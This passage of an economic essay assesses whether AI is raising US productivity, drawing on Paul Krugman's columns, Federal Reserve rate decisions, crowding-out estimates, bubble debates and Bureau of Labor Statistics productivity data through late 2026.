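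Those early cuts fit a distinction that Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee drew in May. According to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), Goolsbee thinks the right policy depends on whether people expect the boom. A surprise surge, as in 1995, lowers inflation and allows the Fed to lower rates. If everyone already expects the surge to continue, as in 1999, people spend and invest ahead of it, and the Fed may have to raise rates. The AI boom looks more like 1999 because companies are already spending heavily to prepare for it.

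Other economists reached the same conclusion as Krugman. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, argues that faster productivity growth raises the neutral interest rate, which neither stimulates the economy nor slows it. Part of his explanation, quoted in QOSHE's *An Interest-Rate Fallacy* (2026), is that households can save less when they expect to be richer. Klein (2026) similarly concludes from the 1990s, in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, that real rates would be higher than they are if a lasting boom were under way.

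This argument weakens Krugman's October 2023 claim that an AI boom could take care of the federal debt. Higher interest rates would offset the effect of faster growth on the debt.

Warsh became chairman in May 2026 and did not deliver the cuts. He had told CNBC the year before that "AI is going to make almost everything cost less" (Blockworks, *AI could send interest rates higher*). The Fed held rates in July, then raised them by a quarter of a point in September, its first increase in three years (CBS News, *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation*, 2026). In October it held its rate at 3.75 to 4 percent, while two policymakers, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, pushed for another increase (Gioino, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, 2026). Warsh called productivity growth "strong" and inflation "too high" (*Transcript of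 Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026).

Krugman was right that strong productivity growth does not necessarily allow the Fed to cut interest rates. It is less clear whether he was right about the reason, because the Iran war had also pushed up energy prices, and the Fed might have had to raise rates even without an AI boom.

### Azhar's figures

Krugman opened his June 2026 primer, *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, by granting that AI was "certainly not a passing fad". Five days later he recorded *Talking With Azeem Azhar* (2026) with Azhar, a technology analyst who founded the newsletter Exponential View. He said that even skeptics had to admit that AI had "leapt over all of the previous barriers", but also that it felt like a "Solow moment", with AI still missing from the productivity statistics.

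Azhar's explanation was that AI was still a small business. His team had spent months estimating how much customers pay for it, counting each dollar once even when an AI company passes part of it on to a cloud provider. They estimated about $90 billion for the twelve months to May 2026, and an annual rate of $150 billion by the end of that period. The American economy produces about $32 trillion a year, so Krugman put spending at roughly half a percent of GDP. That is too high for American spending alone, since Azhar said that only $60 billion of the $90 billion was American. If the same two-thirds applies to the $150 billion, the American share is about 0.3 percent of GDP.

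Spending on AI doesn't put a hard limit on the gains, because customers may get much more out of AI than they pay for it. But for spending of 0.3 percent of GDP to raise national output by 1 percent, customers would have to get more than three dollars of extra output for each dollar they spent. Azhar had asked executives at about 30 finance businesses in New York, and none could point to an improvement of even a tenth of a percent, though all of them planned to spend more the next year.

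Azhar compared revenue per employee at several companies to show what might be possible later. It is about $400,000 at a consultancy like McKinsey and $2 million to $2.5 million at Meta or Google. It is close to $7 million at Mercor, which has used AI from the start, and close to $10 million at Anthropic.

Krugman asked what those numbers would look like per dollar of invested capital. New Jersey's oil refineries also have enormous revenue per employee, he said, because they have hardly any workers, "just monstrous capital installations". A company that replaces workers with expensive equipment raises its labor productivity, but not necessarily its TFP.

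Azhar replied that Anthropic had raised tens of billions of dollars, not hundreds of billions, and had made a profit in one quarter ahead of schedule. But he did not know how much of the capital went into developing the next model. Anthropic also rents computing power from companies that own the data centers, so the money it has raised doesn't include all the capital it uses. Revenue overstates what a firm itself produces. Azhar had illustrated his method with a customer who pays OpenAI a dollar, of which 60 cents goes to Microsoft for servers. At that ratio, $10 million of revenue per employee would leave $4 million of the firm's own output, before subtracting other costs. Krugman's objection therefore stands, at least until someone does the calculation with all the capital included.

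The finance executives could be evidence for either of the explanations Krugman and Wolf had discussed. Azhar thinks they are learning by doing, and he reminded Krugman that half of American companies had to electrify before productivity rose. Krugman was more inclined to see a fad. That summer, in *The Chips Are Down*, he described companies that had graded workers on how much they used AI, then told them to use less once AI providers raised their prices. He attributed the grading to fear of missing out in "the corporate bureaucracy". He also cited recent studies in which AI greatly increased people's output, most obviously of computer code, but benefited the business much less. He didn't rule out a boom, and thought cheaper models might still deliver the large productivity benefits with less computing power.

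### Crowding out

Krugman told Azhar in June that he was surprised interest rates weren't higher, given the AI boom and the federal deficit. Real rates were then about 2 percent, compared with about 4 percent at the peak of the 1990s boom. Long-term rates jumped over the next few months. The standard 30-year mortgage rate rose from about 6 percent just before the Iran war to almost 7.3 percent by early October, which adds $431 a month to payments on a $500,000 loan.

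In *Booms, Bombs and Bonds* (27 September 2026), Krugman's "best guess" was that AI investment was the main cause of the jump in bond yields, though he still had some doubts. A week later, in *Who Dropped the Bonds?* (2026), he argued that the evidence did not point to fear of an American default or of runaway inflation. He thought the war had triggered the jump by changing what investors expected from the Fed, but that the largest source was probably AI companies' demand for funds.

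From there he moved to a stronger claim. In *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026) he argued that spending on data centers was "crowding out" other investment. Economists usually say this of governments. When the economy is near full employment and a government borrows more, it has to offer a higher interest rate to attract the money, and some private firms then drop their plans. Krugman pointed out that a large enough private borrower has the same effect. (In a slump, extra spending can instead encourage private investment by giving firms more customers.)

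The higher interest rates affect AI companies less than other borrowers. AI companies spend mostly on equipment and software, and their specialized chips lose their value within a few years. Interest is a small part of the cost of such short-lived assets but a large part of the cost of a house or an office building, so AI companies keep spending while builders cut back. AI companies also compete with other industries for electricity and memory chips.

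For evidence, Krugman compared business investment in information processing and software with all other investment, each as a share of GDP since the start of 2023. As the technology share climbed, the other share fell. In the 1990s boom it had risen. An accounting identity helps to explain how that was possible:

investment in the country = national saving + net inflow of capital from abroad

In the 1990s foreigners sent a great deal of capital to the United States, so technology investment and other investment could both grow. Krugman sees no such surge in the current balance-of-payments figures. If national saving doesn't rise either, every extra dollar for a data center has to come out of some other investment.

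Other investment could have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI, so the two lines on Krugman's chart don't prove that AI caused the decline. In *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (2026), he credits the Biden administration's clean-energy policies with a rapid rise in business construction, which could have fallen from that peak without AI. Three weeks after the crowding-out post, Warsh said that high-tech investment was leading the acceleration in capital spending, but that the acceleration had spread to other categories. This doesn't quite contradict Krugman, because a category can grow in dollars while shrinking as a share of GDP, but growth in other categories makes the crowding out look less severe.

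The starting date is also a problem for the claim of full crowding out. Kedrosky had told Krugman that without AI spending the United States would arguably have been in recession in the first half of 2025. If so, AI spending was supporting the economy then, and full crowding out could only have begun later.

### Ten million jobs

On 11 October, in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026), Krugman estimated what crowding out would do to the demand for workers. He took the cost of data centers from a paper by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh. The calculation goes like this:

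- A typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and, once it is running, employs 50 to 150 people.
- The average American worker has about $700,000 of fixed capital. Spent elsewhere, $8.2 billion would support 8.2 billion ÷ 700,000 ≈ 11,700 jobs, about a hundred times as many.
- Van Nieuwerburgh expects the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, to spend more than $10 trillion on them through 2032. Krugman concludes that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer workers than it would have employed elsewhere.

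Dividing $10 trillion by $700,000 gives about 14 million, so his figure is cautious given his inputs. He called it a back-of-the-envelope estimate and stressed that unemployment would not rise by ten million. Weaker demand for labor would affect pay instead. A week later, in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), he expected slower wage growth and thought real wages could conceivably fall.

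Two of the assumptions are doubtful: that data centers displace other investment dollar for dollar, and that the lost investment would have supported jobs at the average rate. Krugman names housing as one of the sectors hit hardest, and a finished house employs almost nobody, so the larger housing's share of the lost investment, the fewer permanent jobs are at stake.

The same figures can be used to roughly estimate the loss of productivity. At $700,000 each, some 160 million American workers have about $112 trillion of capital. Taking away $10 trillion would reduce that by about 9 percent and, if capital earns a third of national income, lower output per hour by about 3 percent. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes complete crowding out and ignores depreciation. The loss is small compared with the gain of about 15 percent that Krugman had called plausible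 in 2023, but larger than the 1 to 1.5 percent that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add to GDP. Whether the diversion of capital is a mistake therefore depends mostly on the size of the eventual gains, which Krugman has always said nobody knows.

Along with the estimate, Krugman changed his view of AI's effect on workers. In 2023 he thought AI would more likely than not reduce income inequality, and as late as June 2026 he doubted it would do labor great harm. He now gave a "much more pessimistic take", and said the scale of the spending had become more obvious since then.

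### Noah Smith's reply

Smith's essay on the benefits of the AI boom, published on 5 October, answered the post of 30 September in which Krugman wrote that AI does nothing for most Americans. It doesn't address the crowding-out argument or the ten million jobs, because the crowding-out post appeared a day later. Krugman's evidence in the September post was that business construction had been flat under Trump despite the AI boom. Only about a third of the cost of a training campus goes into the building and its power supply, and American firms import most of the computing hardware.

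Smith objected that anyone interested in construction jobs should count jobs rather than spending. Construction employment has grown since late 2022, both in number and as a share of the workforce, even though the government was deporting workers from an industry in which 13 percent are undocumented. The trades that data centers need have gained the most, and construction workers' real wages have risen since mid-2022. Smith also thinks Krugman "basically ignored" the benefits to public finances, the wider economy and consumers.

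Smith has the better evidence on construction jobs, though counting from late 2022 includes factory and clean-energy construction from the Biden years. The jobs are also temporary, while Krugman's later estimate concerns permanent ones. The crowding-out argument also applies to labor, since near full employment an electrician who wires a data center is probably not wiring something else.

The other benefits are harder to dismiss. Krugman had argued in 2023 that faster growth would raise tax revenue, and Kedrosky's point about the recession concerns a macroeconomic benefit of the kind Smith means. Consumers also gain, but their gains may do little to raise measured productivity.

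### The bubble question

In *Warning*, published in late 2025, Krugman's "personal guess" was that AI was in a bubble. A year later he was less sure. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, published on 8 November 2026, he noted that hyperscaler stocks had fallen 27 percent from their peak, but he declined to say whether the boom was a bubble and considered only what would follow if it were. He wrote that a burst would "almost surely" cause a recession, probably a worse one than followed the 1990s boom, and unemployment would stay high for years. He also wrote that the payoffs from AI "still aren't clear in the data".

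Four days later, in *bubbel trubbel* (2026), he discussed the question with Furman and with Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers. Krugman called himself "surprisingly uncertain". He found the valuations hard to understand, because the big spenders of the dot-com years captured few of the gains from the internet. But he saw none of the popular mania he remembered from the late 1990s, when bars showed financial news instead of sports. Established companies were doing most of the spending, and he wondered whether their billionaire founders were having a "tech-bro midlife crisis" and trying to repeat their former glory.

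Bernstein called AI "probably a bubble". He and his co-author Ryan Cummings had compared what AI companies were spending with what they could plausibly earn. He had since become more worried because the companies were borrowing more. Furman said he changed his mind about this from day to day. High profits are hard to sustain because customers can switch easily between AI models, and many will find that an older model does the job. But he had called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, and its stock had since risen about 2,000 percent. Even a small chance that one AI company will dominate the economy could justify its stock price.

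None of this is much evidence about productivity. Bernstein, the most convinced of the three that there is a bubble, also expects AI to give productivity a significant, perhaps transformative, boost. Investors can lose money on a technology that still raises productivity. The computer-driven productivity boom continued for several years after technology stocks crashed in 2000.

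## What the American productivity figures show so far

American labor productivity grew by 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from the September edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and the 2023 figure comes from the March edition. They cover the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government, nonprofit organizations and households and produces about three-quarters of GDP.

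American productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but it was only 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6 percent figure is what growth would be if the quarter's pace continued for a whole year. Productivity actually rose by about 0.9 percent in those three months, and annualizing the increase multiplies any error in it by about four. The 2.1 percent figure compares levels a year apart, so it is a better guide to the trend.

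| Quarter | Growth at an annual rate | Growth over four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | −0.9% | 2.0% |
| 2025, second | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 2025, third | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| 2025, fourth | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 2026, first | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| 2026, second | 2.1% | 2.2% (before revision) |
| 2026, third | 3.6% | 2.1% |

Even the four-quarter growth rate can be misleading. It reached 2.9 percent in early 2026, although that quarter was weak, because the drop from a year earlier was no longer part of the calculation. The strong third quarter didn't raise the rate, because it replaced an even stronger quarter.

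The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises its estimates. In March it put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8 percent, but by September it had cut this to 1.6 percent. It later raised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. The 3.6 percent figure for the third quarter is also preliminary, and was still the latest estimate at the start of December.

### Back to the long-run average

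Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. This increase only brings growth back to about its average since 1947. Growth was nearly 3 percent a year during the computer boom of 1995 to 2004, according to the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson, who reviewed the evidence in August 2026 for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization. He calculates that a decade of growth at 2.2 percent instead of 1.5 would leave GDP per person 7 percent higher. Even if AI caused all of the speedup, its contribution to annual growth would be about half of what Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023.

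Optimists can point to faster productivity growth at nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP. Their productivity grew by 2.9 percent in 2025 and by 3.1 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026.

The total factor productivity figures are less encouraging for them. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), published in March, when the bureau still estimated 2025 labor productivity growth at 2.2 percent.

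| Period | Labor productivity growth per year | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Total factor productivity growth fell by almost half in 2025, a year in which many more firms adopted AI, and that drop explains most of the slowdown in labor productivity. Capital deepening added 0.9 percentage points to labor productivity growth that year, slightly less than in 2024, despite investment in data centers.

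The 2025 estimate is rough because the Bureau sorts capital for the latest year into 6 types instead of the usual 90 and can't separate AI servers from forklifts. Servers wear out or become obsolete quickly, so a dollar spent on them has to earn more each year than a dollar spent on longer-lived machinery. If firms shifted toward servers in 2025, the Bureau may have understated capital growth, which would put true TFP growth below 0.8 percent.

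### Brynjolfsson's take-off

In February 2026, before the official full-year figure for 2025 was published, Erik Brynjolfsson argued that the AI take-off was already visible. He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025. Part of his evidence was a revision that removed about 403,000 jobs from the government's payroll count. If fewer people produced the same output, each hour of work must have produced more.

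The revision raised productivity, but not by much. About 160 million Americans work, so 403,000 jobs are roughly a quarter of 1 percent of all jobs. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics included the new job counts in March, it lowered hours worked in every quarter from the spring of 2024 to the fall of 2025 and left output unchanged. Some of the extra growth therefore belonged to 2024, and the Bureau raised that year's growth rate by 0.2 points to 3.0 percent.

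The Bureau's first estimate of productivity growth for 2025 was 2.2 percent, half a point below Brynjolfsson's, and it has since lowered that to 2.1. The Bureau's figure compares average productivity in 2025 with the average in 2024. Growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 was 2.8 percent in the March release, almost exactly Brynjolfsson's estimate, though the Bureau had lowered it to 2.5 percent by September. His estimate was therefore reasonable as a measure of growth during 2025. But productivity had grown by 2.3 percent during 2024 on the same measure, so the pickup was small.

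### A worked J-curve

Brynjolfsson explained the timing with the productivity J-curve, which he developed with Syverson and Daniel Rock. Statisticians count the cost of reorganizing a firm but not the value of the result. If the firm paid the same staff to build an office, the office would count as output.

Suppose a firm uses 1,000 hours of labor a year, and each hour produces $100 of goods. For two years it assigns 50 of those hours to redesigning its work around AI. In the fourth year everyone is back to making goods, and the new methods raise output by 3 percent.

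| Year | Hours spent on redesign | Measured output | Output including the redesign | Measured growth of productivity | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | | |
| 2 | 50 | $95,000 | $100,000 | −5.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 50 | $95,000 | $100,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0 | $103,000 | $103,000 | 8.4% | 3.0% |

The firm has made one modest improvement, but it appears to get worse and then improve spectacularly. TFP is also misleading in the fourth year because the firm now owns $10,000 worth of better organization that no one has recorded as capital. If capital normally earns 15 percent a year, half of the extra $3,000 is an ordinary return on that investment, but the statistics attribute the full $3,000 to TFP.

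In the third year measured growth is correct, even though the firm is still investing. Measured growth is too low only while uncounted investment is rising relative to output. A jump like the fourth year's requires that investment to fall or its returns to grow faster than it does. Brynjolfsson thought those returns were starting to appear in the economy. He may be right about some leading companies, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so most of the reorganizing is probably still to come. If so, the J-curve predicts that official figures will understate growth for some time yet.

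Syverson thinks it is too early to say where on the curve the economy is. His work with Brynjolfsson and Rock found that, for other technologies, the understatement could last well over a decade. That would fit Krugman's forecast of the 2030s at least as well as a take-off in 2025. The J-curve is difficult to use as evidence because it can fit both weak growth, as the investment phase, and strong growth, as the payoff. Someone would have to measure the hidden investment to find out which explanation is right.

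### Other reasons for the pickup

A single year of data can't settle the matter, and the speedup began too early for AI to have started it. Syverson dates it to mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT, when investment in AI was still tiny relative to the economy. He treats most of the earlier rise and fall in productivity as a statistical effect of the pandemic, which changed who was working and how fully firms used their capacity. He also notes that more people changed jobs and started businesses during the recovery, at about the time growth picked up. AI could still have become the cause later, and he considers this more plausible the longer the faster growth lasts.

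In November, Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve concluded somewhat more firmly that AI's effect on national productivity appeared small so far, and that the recent pickup was probably due to factors that predated the spread of generative AI.

Data center construction is another possible cause. Construction crews and equipment makers add to output even if the finished data centers never make anyone more productive. If a surge of orders lets firms use their existing staff and machines more fully, output per hour rises for a while. That gain would come from spending on AI rather than from using it, and it could disappear when the spending slows.

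Weak hiring also affects the productivity figures. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, said in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) that slow growth of the labor force was holding down hours worked. In the third quarter of 2026, output rose at an annual rate of 3.7 percent and hours at only 0.1 percent. Annual output growth slowed from 3.1 percent in 2023 to 2.5 percent in 2025, but productivity growth was about the same in both years because growth in hours also slowed.

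This would happen if AI let companies expand without hiring, but also if companies couldn't find workers, or were nervous about taking them on, and got by with the people they had. Weak hiring can also slow productivity growth. Nicole Cervi, an economist at Wells Fargo, told Marketplace that productivity might be growing faster if more people were moving to jobs that suited them better.

### Industries that use AI and industries that make it

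If AI is raising productivity, growth should have improved most in the industries that use it most. Syverson tested this by comparing each sector's contribution to national productivity growth in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. Sectors that used AI more tended to show bigger improvements, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

Retail is largely responsible for the weak correlation between AI use and productivity acceleration, because its productivity accelerated sharply although it uses little AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be chance, but Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient sector puts him on "thin statistical ice". His later period also starts three years before ChatGPT's release. The sectors that use AI most are information, finance and professional services, which already used a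 lot of software, so even a strong correlation might be due to older technology.

The latest official figures for total factor productivity (TFP) by industry, released on 20 November 2026, do not clearly link the gains to either the users or the makers of AI. Targeted News Service reported that TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade. In 2024, it rose in 13 of 21, led by retail and farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). By contrast, productivity growth sped up in almost every branch of manufacturing after electrification.

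Wholesalers don't build AI models or make chips, although some sell computer equipment and may have gained from the data-center boom. Their labor productivity rose by 4.4 percent in 2025, and retailers' rose by 2.9 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). Part of the wholesale gain may be a rebound, since the sector's total factor productivity fell by 1.2 percent in 2024. Retailers' total factor productivity rose by 6.0 percent that year (the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity and related data, 2024*). The gains in both industries could come from logistics and ordinary software, as Walmart's did in the 1990s.

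The best evidence for an AI effect comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010. For the whole economy, the figures were 2.2 and 1.2 percent.

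The sector employs 1.8 percent of workers, but the blog's data imply that each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so the sector accounts for about 7 percent of national output. At that weight, its speedup would add about 0.4 points to national growth, more than a third of the increase in that growth over its average since 2010. That estimate is probably too high, because it uses inflation-adjusted output and the sector's prices have risen more slowly than most.

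But this is output per worker, and data centers need a great deal of capital and very few workers. In 2024 the information sector produced 4.1 percent more output with slightly less labor but 6.5 percent more capital, and its TFP rose by just 0.8 percent. Krugman's objection to Azeem Azhar's figures on revenue per employee applies here too. Until a similar breakdown is available for 2026, the 13.7 percent is better evidence of heavy investment in the sector than of AI making it more efficient.

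### A bet and a budget forecast

Brynjolfsson has a bet on these figures with Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University who doubts that recent inventions can match electricity or the combustion engine. Brynjolfsson wins if labor productivity in nonfarm business grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average over the 2020s.

Brynjolfsson is well ahead in the bet. Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year for almost seven years, so he needs only about 1 percent a year through 2029 to win. If growth now fell back to the 1.5 percent of the 2010s, the decade would still average almost 2 percent. A win would not show that he was right about AI, however, because the bet is settled by the growth rate, whatever its cause, and some of his lead predates ChatGPT.

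In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), whose projections Congress uses for the federal budget, added an effect of AI to its productivity baseline. This may look like a rejection of Krugman's 2023 advice that language models in their form at the time should change such projections little, if at all.

The CBO waited almost three years, though, and by then AI models were much better than the ones Krugman had described. His advice for the decade also allowed for a small adjustment. An extra tenth of a percentage point of growth each year would make productivity about 1 percent higher after ten years, which is consistent with his view, but the extra 1.5 points a year that Goldman forecast would have contradicted it.

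### How long a boom would take to show

Quarterly productivity figures vary too much to show yet whether a boom has begun. Productivity grew at an average annual rate of 2.3 percent over the eleven quarters from the start of 2024 to the fall of 2026, but individual quarters ranged from −0.9 to 5.2 percent. The usual margin of error around that average is a little over 1 percentage point in each direction. The resulting range includes both the 1.5 percent growth rate of the 2010s and 3 percent, which is roughly what Goldman's forecast would mean if its boom had already begun. This calculation treats the quarters as independent, but in practice an error in one quarter often reverses in the next, so the true margin is probably smaller.

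At the same level of noise, it would take about two years to confirm a speedup of 1.5 points and about seven years to confirm one of 0.7 points. Identifying AI as the cause would also require evidence from firms and industries.

Krugman's forecast has therefore not yet been properly tested. He expected growth of about 2 percent in 2025 and 2026, with no clear contribution from AI, but that result is also consistent with the gains never coming or arriving in 2027. If a boom on Goldman's scale began in 2027, the national figures should show it by about 2029, early enough to contradict his forecast. If a boom of 0.7 points began in 2030, as his column would allow, economists might still be arguing in 2036 about whether it had happened.
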